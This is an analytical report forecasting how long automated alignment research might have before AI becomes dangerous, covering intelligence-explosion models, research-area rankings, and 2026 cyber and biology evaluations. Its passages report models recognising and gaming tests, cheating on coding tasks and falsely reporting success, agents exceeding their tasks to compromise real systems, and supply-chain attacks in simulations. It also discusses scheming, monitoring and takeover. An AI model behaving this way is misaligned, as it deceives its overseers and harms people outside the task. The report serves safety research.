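Progress speeds up with each doubling if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Tom Davidson's best guess in 2022 was an *r* of 2, which gives a ratio of about 0.7 and a total of 12 months for six doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked through two examples, with *r* at about 2.3 and 4, which would shorten the total to 11 and 9 months. Raising *r* from 2 to 4 therefore shortens the window by only about three months, while lowering it from 2 to just under 1 would more than double the window.

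Software progress can't keep accelerating forever, because there is a limit to what any given chip can do. The formula leaves out this limit, so it can describe the period between the two thresholds but not where AI progress eventually stops.

### Can research speed up without more chips?

In 2025, Forethought, the research organisation that publishes Davidson's work, gave a probability of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. This is a much milder claim than AI 2027 makes, because it requires progress to average only a little over three times its recent pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland had software progress alone running at 25 times normal speed as soon as AI matched the best researchers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Forethought also counted the progress that usually comes from extra computing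 power. But even if software accounts for only half of normal progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, Forethought's threshold corresponds to software progress at about six times its usual pace, still well below 25.

The main objection to both forecasts is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company had a million automated researchers but the same data centres as before, most of their experiments would have to wait for chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics who take this seriously expect a gradual takeoff over decades, in which AI has to help build more chip factories before it can improve much further. The AI 2027 team replies that better researchers get more out of each chip, and that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms.

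The reply is right that software matters, but those algorithms improved while companies were also buying far more chips, so nobody has observed how fast software improves when the stock of chips is fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland did try to account for this bottleneck. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that losing 90 per cent of their computing power would slow their work to 60 per cent of its current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent because researchers at leading companies use more computing power. They then estimated that a staff working 30 times faster on the same chips would make progress only about seven times faster.

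That number is very sensitive to the poll. With the unadjusted 60 per cent, the same reasoning gives a factor of 14 instead of seven, and the total speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher would be about 50 instead of 25. With the poll's lowest answer, 20 per cent, the factor would be less than three and the total speed-up about 10. The length of the window therefore depends heavily on a few people's impressions of how much they need their chips.

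A chip shortage also changes the ratio between successive doubling times. Suppose that doubling the AI labour speeds up research by only 41 per cent, because the added researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. An *r* of 2 then gives a ratio of 1 instead of 0.7, so each doubling takes as long as the last, and six doublings take 24 months instead of 12. Software still improves quickly, but there is no explosion.

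Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If past progress came partly from techniques like this, it would have been slower on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson accepts that this slightly weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly, because he thinks companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

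Software progress may also depend more on data than the word "algorithms" suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Automated researchers could filter and generate data, but some useful data may have to come from the outside world, which won't speed up 25-fold. However, the experiments were tiny by industry standards, so they would have missed the benefits of designs that help only at large scale.

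Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote in December that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders usually assumed. This suggests that software improvements can take AI a long way without larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can train an excellent model with little computing power and still have used a great deal on the experiments needed to learn how.

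### A sudden acceleration in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that seemed to show an acceleration already under way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers measure it after the first and largest stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on this number, and not to cross them until they could monitor their models well enough.

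Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in just over seven weeks as it used to in a year.

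If AI caused this, the software intelligence explosion may have begun. But there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 the company released a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers had built up a backlog of improvements, OpenAI had spare computing power, and the loss fell quickly when the company combined the two. If so, the rate should drop again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

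The shape of the curve fits this explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming almost three years apart, and that the large improvements began with GPT-5.3. The old rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the new one look more dramatic. Mowshowitz also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted it, but OpenAI had admitted its test sample was small.

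Pretraining loss also misses a lot of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model with about the same loss. o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan made a similar objection to using the loss as a limit on AI development. Broader measures of capability also didn't show the sudden break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

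The loss data is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but weak evidence that the window will be short. To forecast the window, we need to know how much of the improvement came from AI and whether each further improvement is getting easier, and we can't infer either from the sevenfold change in the slope.

Some experts have become much more alarmed anyway. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, summarised a podcast in which Christiano said that a takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

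These warnings are about when the window could close and include no direct estimate of when it opens. If a takeover became possible between May and November 2027, and the superhuman AI researcher arrived in the middle of that year, the window would last a few months at most and might not exist. With the same arrival date, a takeover in late 2029 would leave a window of more than two years. Christiano's three-year warning covers both possibilities.

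### What moves the forecast most

The largest uncertainty is the ratio between successive doubling times. If the first doubling takes four months, the window could be 8 months or 40 depending on this ratio, a bigger difference than most of the revisions to the AI 2027 dates. Companies could narrow this down by publishing how quickly their software improves at a fixed level of computing power, and Davidson has asked them to release data for this purpose. An experiment that gave a research team many more AI agents but no more chips would be even more informative, because it would test the bottleneck directly instead of relying on six people's predictions about it.

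The cause of the 2026 acceleration matters especially for forecasts of the next year. The AI Futures Project relied on METR's study of Anthropic, so a backlog of human research at OpenAI wouldn't refute its forecast. But the forecast depends on the guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, and on how quickly AI's contribution has been growing. Lifland and colleagues' model predicted slower progress when it had to match speed-ups of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November than when it had to match only the November figure.

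*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026, on LessWrong) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research taste. The first is predicting which small experiments will still work at large scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The second is telling whether a better test score means a better model in practice, which is harder to measure and takes much longer to find out. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts AI better than top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second kind improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029.

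The 20-month delay may not lengthen the window. Alignment researchers constantly have to judge whether a good test result means that an AI is safe, and this kind of judgement improves slowly in this forecasting model. If alignment research depends on it more than capabilities research does, the delay would postpone automatable alignment research by more than it postpones dangerous AI, which would shorten the window.

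## A ranking of ten research areas: whether alignment skills arrive late

The AI Futures Project's forecasts mostly treat AI research as a single activity, so they leave open whether alignment research will speed up as soon as the rest. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides AI research into ten areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, and ranks them by how soon AI is likely to speed them up tenfold. Its author spent about a week on it and concluded that most of the capabilities areas would reach that speedup first.

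He uses two invented scenarios to explain why the order matters. In the first, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research depends on new concepts and speeds up only in 2032. Two years at ten times normal speed produce twenty years of ordinary capabilities progress, so AI could easily reach the closing threshold before the opening one. In the second, a chip shortage holds back capabilities research until 2032, and by then AI has solved the main safety problems.

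A tenfold speed-up is a slightly lower bar than the opening threshold. If people's time is the only limit, it requires AI to do 90 per cent of the work. The forecast also ranks the areas without giving dates, so a large difference in rank between two areas could mean a few weeks or several years.

### How the author scored the areas

He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning that the factor makes the area easy to speed up. He based his ratings on skimming a sample of papers from each area and reading AI-written reports about what its researchers do every day. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings, then averaged the two sets, weighting his own five parts to the models' three. For two factors, he gathered slightly more evidence by counting papers on Google Scholar to estimate how much training data existed, and by having Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers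 from each area for how much insight they required.

An area's score is the weighted average of its seven ratings. The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45, a gap of 1.24. The last column below shows how much of that gap comes from each factor.

| Factor (what a high rating means) | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
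| Feedback quality (success is easy to verify) | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Computing power (chips are not the bottleneck) | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Insight (the work is mostly routine engineering) | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Task length (tasks are short) | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Economic incentive (companies want to automate it) | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Scheming (a misaligned AI would do little damage) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
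| Data (AI can learn from many papers and programs) | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scores highest at 7.35. Alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04. The two highest-scoring safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities and AI control, both involve a lot of engineering. AI control develops ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned.

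| Area | Type | Score | Score without feedback quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | capabilities | 7.35 | 7.29 |
| Training and inference efficiency | capabilities | 7.09 | 6.25 |
| Data generation | capabilities | 6.22 | 6.31 |
| Post-training | capabilities | 6.21 | 5.73 |
| Dangerous capability tests | safety | 5.93 | 6.87 |
| AI control | safety | 5.78 | 6.35 |
| Interpretability | safety | 5.53 | 6.21 |
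| Pre-training algorithms | capabilities | 5.37 | 4.50 |
| Scalable oversight | safety | 4.76 | 5.12 |
| Alignment theory | safety | 4.04 | 5.13 |

### What the result depends on

Leaving out feedback quality shrinks the gap between the averages from 1.24 to 0.08. Dangerous capability tests and AI control move up to second and third place, and pre-training drops to last. With computing power weighted as heavily as it is here, nearly the whole result depends on how easily people can tell good research from bad.

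Computing power has almost as large an effect in the opposite direction, and leaving it out would widen the gap to 3.23. Leaving out both factors gives a gap of 2.65, because nearly all the others favour capabilities research. The smaller factors therefore decide the forecast only if poor feedback holds back safety research about as much as scarce chips hold back capabilities research. The author chose both weights by judgement and says his conclusions are sensitive to them.

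Adding up the ratings may also overrate alignment theory. It gets more than 70 per cent of its points from needing no chips, which is little help if nobody can tell whether an AI's theory is right. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the ratings instead, so one very low rating can greatly lower the whole score. Theory then falls from 4.0 to 2.7, and the gap between safety and capabilities grows to about 1.6.

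One commenter suspected that the result depended on the fear of scheming. The author replied that it didn't, and the gap is indeed still 0.94 without that factor. But the commenter pointed out that AI systems may not scheme at all, in which case alignment research might keep up with capabilities research. A small penalty in every case is a poor way to represent a danger that might ruin the research or might never appear. The author agreed that a better model would treat the two possibilities separately.

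Another commenter, Ben West, proposed an eighth factor, whether an area can use large amounts of mediocre work. Control researchers need attacks to test their defences against, so a hundred clumsy examples of an AI hiding a back door in a program are useful to them, whereas a hundred mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are probably worthless. The author liked the idea and thought it would favour control, dangerous capability tests and data generation, but didn't add it to the model.

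### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its results. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text, has improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts anything new. They can't test conceptual research in either of these ways.

Research that is easier to check often needs more computing power. Much capabilities research aims to improve a number, but finding out whether the number improved may require training a model. Conceptual research needs hardly any equipment but is very hard to check. Most experimental alignment research is normal science, and its experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments do. There could be exceptions that need a lot of it. For example, if ordinary pre-training turned out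 to produce schemers, alignment researchers would have to experiment with pre-training itself.

Good feedback speeds up automation because developers can train an AI directly on the score. Even without training, they can try many approaches and keep whatever works. When people judge badly, the AI may learn to appeal to their biases or cheat the test, or it may produce work that nobody can evaluate.

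Alignment researchers can't safely measure the thing they care about, according to Bowkis and colleagues. A capabilities team can train a model, run a benchmark and try again, but an alignment team can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. It has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they reveal about the powerful model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the same reason for thinking that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities.

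In most sciences, researchers can recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but physicists eventually dropped the idea because of experiments and better theories. But in alignment, a company that relies on a mistaken safety assessment might release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with capabilities research, where a failed training run usually wastes only time and money.

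He is still fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part. Companies also want AI to design products and cure diseases, and much of that work has no simple score either, so they have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating it. Automated experiments could then help people evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed them could find them with AI help. But this might come too late if a company puts nearly all its effort into automating capabilities research, and gets good at evaluating harder-to-score work only once its systems are much more powerful and more likely to scheme.

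### Will capabilities research stay easy to measure?

The commenter who asked about scheming also thought the forecast was wrong about task length. AI systems may soon excel at tasks that take hours but still fail at tasks that take months. Capabilities researchers will want to improve them on the long tasks, and the obvious way to test an improvement is to run the system on such tasks. If AI can already do most week-long tasks, a useful test may take more than a week, so researchers must find a way to speed it up or a quicker substitute.

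Alignment researchers have never been able to test directly whether an AI is behaving well only until it can seize power, because they would have to give it that power and watch. They use substitutes instead, many of which take minutes or hours. On this view, much alignment research could continue with AI systems that handle only short tasks, while capabilities research slowed down.

The commenter made exceptions to the objection for two capabilities areas. Making a model cheaper to run doesn't require new measurements of its abilities, since they stay the same, and pre-training researchers can already use the loss as a good substitute for such measurements. The loss misses many improvements from later training, so the objection still applies to that work.

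The author deferred to the commenter on task length in his reply and asked for more detail, but said he expected capabilities to come first mainly because of feedback quality. The commenter then decided that the objection was really about feedback quality. That makes it more damaging, because feedback quality has two and a half times the weight of task length. If the three capabilities areas without an exception had feedback as poor as the average safety area, the gap would fall by half, to 0.62. If all three had the lowest possible feedback rating, capabilities research would still be ahead by 0.2.

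The objection therefore narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. It also leaves out that alignment researchers have less reason to trust their substitute tests. A company can check a quick capabilities test against the slow one a few weeks later, but alignment researchers have no real takeover attempt to check theirs against.

Capabilities research may also need more insight than the ratings assume. All five capabilities areas refine today's language models, and none covers a discovery like the transformer, the network design those models are built on. A commenter raised this on the LessWrong copy of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, and the author accepted that his forecast would matter much less if progress came from a different kind of AI.

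### Models that recognise tests

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, also expects automation to favour capabilities research, and gives a reason the ranking doesn't include. A model that knows it is being tested can behave well for the test. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned being evaluated in about 1 per cent of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of that awareness in 29 per cent. Suppressing the internal signal made the model behave somewhat worse. An automated researcher trying to raise scores on such tests may therefore produce a model better at recognising tests.

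Lermen contrasts this with capabilities benchmarks, on which he says a model can't fake a high score. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the best score rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to over 85 per cent by early 2026. But models sometimes fake success at programming. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of samples. The difference is that people tend to discover faked programming skill when they use the software, whereas faked good behaviour may last until the model has a chance to do harm.

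People would also struggle to check the research by reading it. Lermen estimates that 10,000 fast agents could write about 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Other AI systems would have to do most of the checking, but building a trustworthy AI overseer is itself an alignment problem, so slow progress in alignment research would also delay the means of checking it.

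Lermen had argued earlier, in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, that AI would make faster progress on capabilities than on alignment, as people have. One reader replied that the strongest objection to automated alignment was the skilled labour needed to catch plausible mistakes, and guessed that this would limit the speed-up to about threefold. That would be the limit if people had to spend a third as long checking each result as they now spend producing it, however many agents were working. Another reader expected checking to become much quicker with tools that flag likely errors.

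### From vague worries to precise questions

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the main bottleneck is formalization, the step before any experiment in which researchers turn a vague concern into a question precise enough to investigate. For instance, to test whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they need a definition that captures the danger. An AI can suggest twenty definitions, but if people choose the wrong one, the test may run perfectly and measure something irrelevant.

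In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment, such as running a known test on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. He expected AI to roughly double people's productivity in formalization, but to do no more than that within 18 months. He thought judgement about which research directions matter would be automated last.

Even a small slow part would limit the whole field. Suppose formalization takes up a quarter of alignment research and AI doubles its speed. The field could then move at most eight times as fast, even if everything else took no time. If formalization takes up half, the limit is four times. AI could be doing almost all capabilities research while alignment research still depended on people to define its problems.

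Africa's evidence for the bottleneck is limited. In three of its five research agendas, his team explicitly said it hadn't found the right precise questions, and he knew of no good benchmark for formalization. He also expected AI to automate mathematical research 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning, which now looks too pessimistic about mathematics. Better mathematical AI makes formalization more valuable, because the AI may quickly prove a theorem about alignment once somebody has worked out which theorem would help.

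Carlsmith is also unsure how much of this judgement people will need. He thinks they could support a safety case with several independent lines of evidence, so that they depend less on any one difficult argument. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the evidence often won't be independent, because much of it relies on the same models and assumptions. If three tests each miss a scheming model one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same flaw. Deciding whether the failures are independent also takes conceptual work.

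### When alignment research would lag, keep pace or lead

Alignment research will probably lag if much of the remaining work is conceptual and people still have to check it. Better experimental skills would help at first, but formalization and checking would soon limit progress. Tools that turn definitions into testable predictions could bring a sudden improvement. Africa also thinks good research taste may be mostly reasoning and search, in which case AI might acquire it quickly.

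Alignment research could keep pace with capabilities research if most of the remaining work is experimental. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects automated capabilities researchers to be good at designing and running alignment experiments, because the skills are much the same. Anthropic has already used AI agents to reduce several alignment failures that benchmarks can measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants the field to build more such benchmarks, since companies already have them for capabilities research and can buy tasks to train on. In the ten-area model, the gap would shrink to 0.06 if safety research had feedback as good as capabilities research has.

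Somebody still has to choose what those benchmarks measure. Cotton-Barratt therefore counts designing them as conceptual work, even though today's experimenters do it and often find it the hardest part of their job. A large supply of benchmarks could make automated alignment research look as fast as capabilities research while the important questions remained unanswered.

The need for chips would have to slow capabilities research much more than the forecast assumes for alignment research to lead. The weight on computing power would need to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 just to make the two averages equal. Developers could also create a lead deliberately by using each new model only for safety research for its first month, as the forecast's author suggests, or by training AI specifically in conceptual reasoning.

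It seems most likely that experimental alignment research will speed up alongside capabilities research, and that conceptual work will follow later. Within OpenAI, agents' success rates already vary widely between types of research task. The window opens only once AI matches top researchers at conceptual work too, so it could open late even if AI is already running most alignment experiments. How late depends partly on whether people use those experiments to get better at judging conceptual research, as Carlsmith proposes, while the systems running them are still safe to use.

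## GPT-6 Astra and the UK cyber tests: a dangerous skill that came early

Poor feedback may delay automated alignment research, but hacking has very good feedback because an attempted break-in either works or fails, and a computer can usually check which. So it is unsurprising that AI systems became excellent at hacking early. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. That was 18 months before the company's target date for an automated AI researcher.

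### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced models before and after their release. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost.

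| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching it and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, which gave the models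 less to search but also fewer ways in.

The setup error matters less for estimating the window than for judging the risk to ordinary companies, because an automated alignment researcher would work inside an AI company's network and have a foothold from the start. The missing defenders matter more, because AI companies monitor their models and the test doesn't show whether a model could avoid being noticed.

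The institute also reported that both Astra models treated the network as an open problem, formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier simulations. An automated alignment researcher needs to do the same things. If hacking at this level depends on general research ability, developers can't easily remove the hacking skill and keep the research ability.

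### From April to December

In April 2026, no model had yet completed the AI Security Institute's easier test, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute estimated that the test's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed half the steps on average.

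A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concluded that large jumps don't always require a new model release. This weakens Leike's case for a minimum window of a few months, since a company can make a model noticeably more dangerous just by continuing to train it.

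The institute also estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period, so hacking skill was not improving faster than programming skill. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the hacking trend predicted. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the institute could no longer measure their limits well.

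*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows another large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on Irregular's hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 per cent, though neither model solved any in the top category. Models also solved the Zero Energy test sooner than the British government expected. The UK's AI minister said officials had not expected this until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

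### Biology and persuasion

Other dangerous skills have developed at different speeds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on biology. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the others had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

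With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. But both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, even though leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests. Laboratory work evidently takes practical skill as well as knowledge. A hacking model doesn't depend on its user's skill in this way, because it can carry out the whole attack itself.

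The trial provides little evidence about models released a year later. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which covers non-novel weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

Persuasion seems further advanced. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In conceptual alignment work, a persuasive AI might make a bad argument look good. But asking for a donation is very different from defending a safety case to experts, so the size of this danger is unclear.

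*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute expected.

### Is the window already closing?

There is a good argument that hacking skill makes a model risky to use as an automated alignment researcher. The job involves writing and running code, using a lot of computing power and working for long periods with little supervision. A model that can break into a hardened network could abuse that access and freedom. If weaker models aren't good enough at research, every useful automated researcher will need strong security around it, and developers may not have that security ready in time.

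Events in 2026 support this worry. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. In one case, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve security, and held back certain larger runs for longer.

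The AI Security Institute had an incident of its own, in which agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. It stopped its riskiest cyber tests and did not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, at least a month later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Safeguards can also interrupt safe work. OpenAI warned users that its monitoring might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some long-running agent tasks. Many alignment experiments are long, and some deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so they seem especially likely to trigger a monitor. Outside researchers may suffer most, because they can't change the safeguards.

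But these interruptions can also be seen as setbacks in using AI for safety work, rather than the end of it. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and later released both Astra models. The institute resumed testing with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Anthropic has used AI agents for some alignment research. None of these organisations concluded that its models were too dangerous to work with.

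The share of research lost to security problems depends on how long the window is. At 20 times today's speed, a six-month window would produce 10 field-years of research. If security problems made researchers lose one month, and safeguards then blocked a fifth of the remaining work, the total would fall to 6.7 field-years. In a two-month window, the same problems would reduce the total from 3.3 field-years to 1.3. Security work that a developer finishes before the window opens therefore matters more if the window is short.

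When a developer pauses the training of its next model, it delays the danger as well as the benefits. But when the institute paused its own tests, AI companies could still develop more capable models, so the institute lost a month of testing without delaying the danger.

The evidence so far fits the second view better, because the pauses were short and the work resumed. That could change if models became able to defeat the monitoring as well as the network. Carlsmith's sweet spot depends partly on computer security, so a model unusually good at hacking for its general ability would leave the sweet spot sooner. Forecasts based on general ability would then overestimate the length of the window.

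How much security a developer needs also depends on how the model behaves, and the evidence on this conflicts. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack off-limits systems instead of completing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects in 29.2 per cent of separate simulations by the institute (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A developer that relied only on OpenAI's tests might give its automated researchers too much freedom.

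### Which closing thresholds the evidence bears on

The cyber results are most relevant to the danger of AI giving individuals catastrophic weapons, although breaking into one company's network is far from a catastrophe. OpenAI limits the most permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users. This helps only until somebody publishes the weights of a similar model, which anyone could then run without safeguards. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that models with public weights were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and it later found a smaller gap. Even with a ten-month lag, a model like GPT-6 Astra would be publicly available by about July 2027.

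Attackers don't seem to be using such advanced skills yet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). More serious attacks might still lead governments to restrict AI research.

A careless rival is a greater threat to the window. Zero Energy simulated a company with valuable research to protect, such as an AI developer. If models can break into such networks for a few hundred dollars, a rival might use one to steal the leader's best model. The leader could then lose months of lead time in a day, and its model could end up with people who take fewer precautions. A real AI company should be harder to rob than an undefended simulation, but it also faces more determined attackers.

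The tests measure one important ability an AI would need to disempower humanity. It would also have to avoid detection, keep its access while people tried to remove it, and gain power outside computer networks. Zero Energy tested none of these abilities. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", so it would be wrong to assume the untested abilities are absent.

The break-ins are almost no evidence about scheming, because the institute told the models to attack. A perfectly obedient model and a scheming one could get the same score. The decline in oversight is more relevant, since it would make a scheming model harder to catch, but it doesn't show that any model is scheming.

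The tests provide little evidence about the full automation of capabilities research. The Astra models' original experiments suggest that AI is gaining some of the necessary skills. However, it is easy to check whether a model has broken into a network, while finding out whether a new way to train AI was a good choice may take a researcher months and a great many chips.

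## Nine Claude agents in five days: how much research fits into a short window

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 gives some early evidence of how fast AI agents could do alignment research inside the window. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open alignment problem for five days and did far better than two human researchers had in seven days.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

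The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. If the strong model just learns to copy the weak one, it will also copy the weak model's mistakes. But the strong model may already have knowledge that the weak one lacks, and good training might bring that knowledge out.

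Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, and the student was about eight times the size of the teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

*PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)*

The best possible result is what the student achieves after training on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent. If the student reaches 65 per cent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so the PGR is 0.25. Having the PGR as a fixed measure of success makes the problem an outcome-gradable task.

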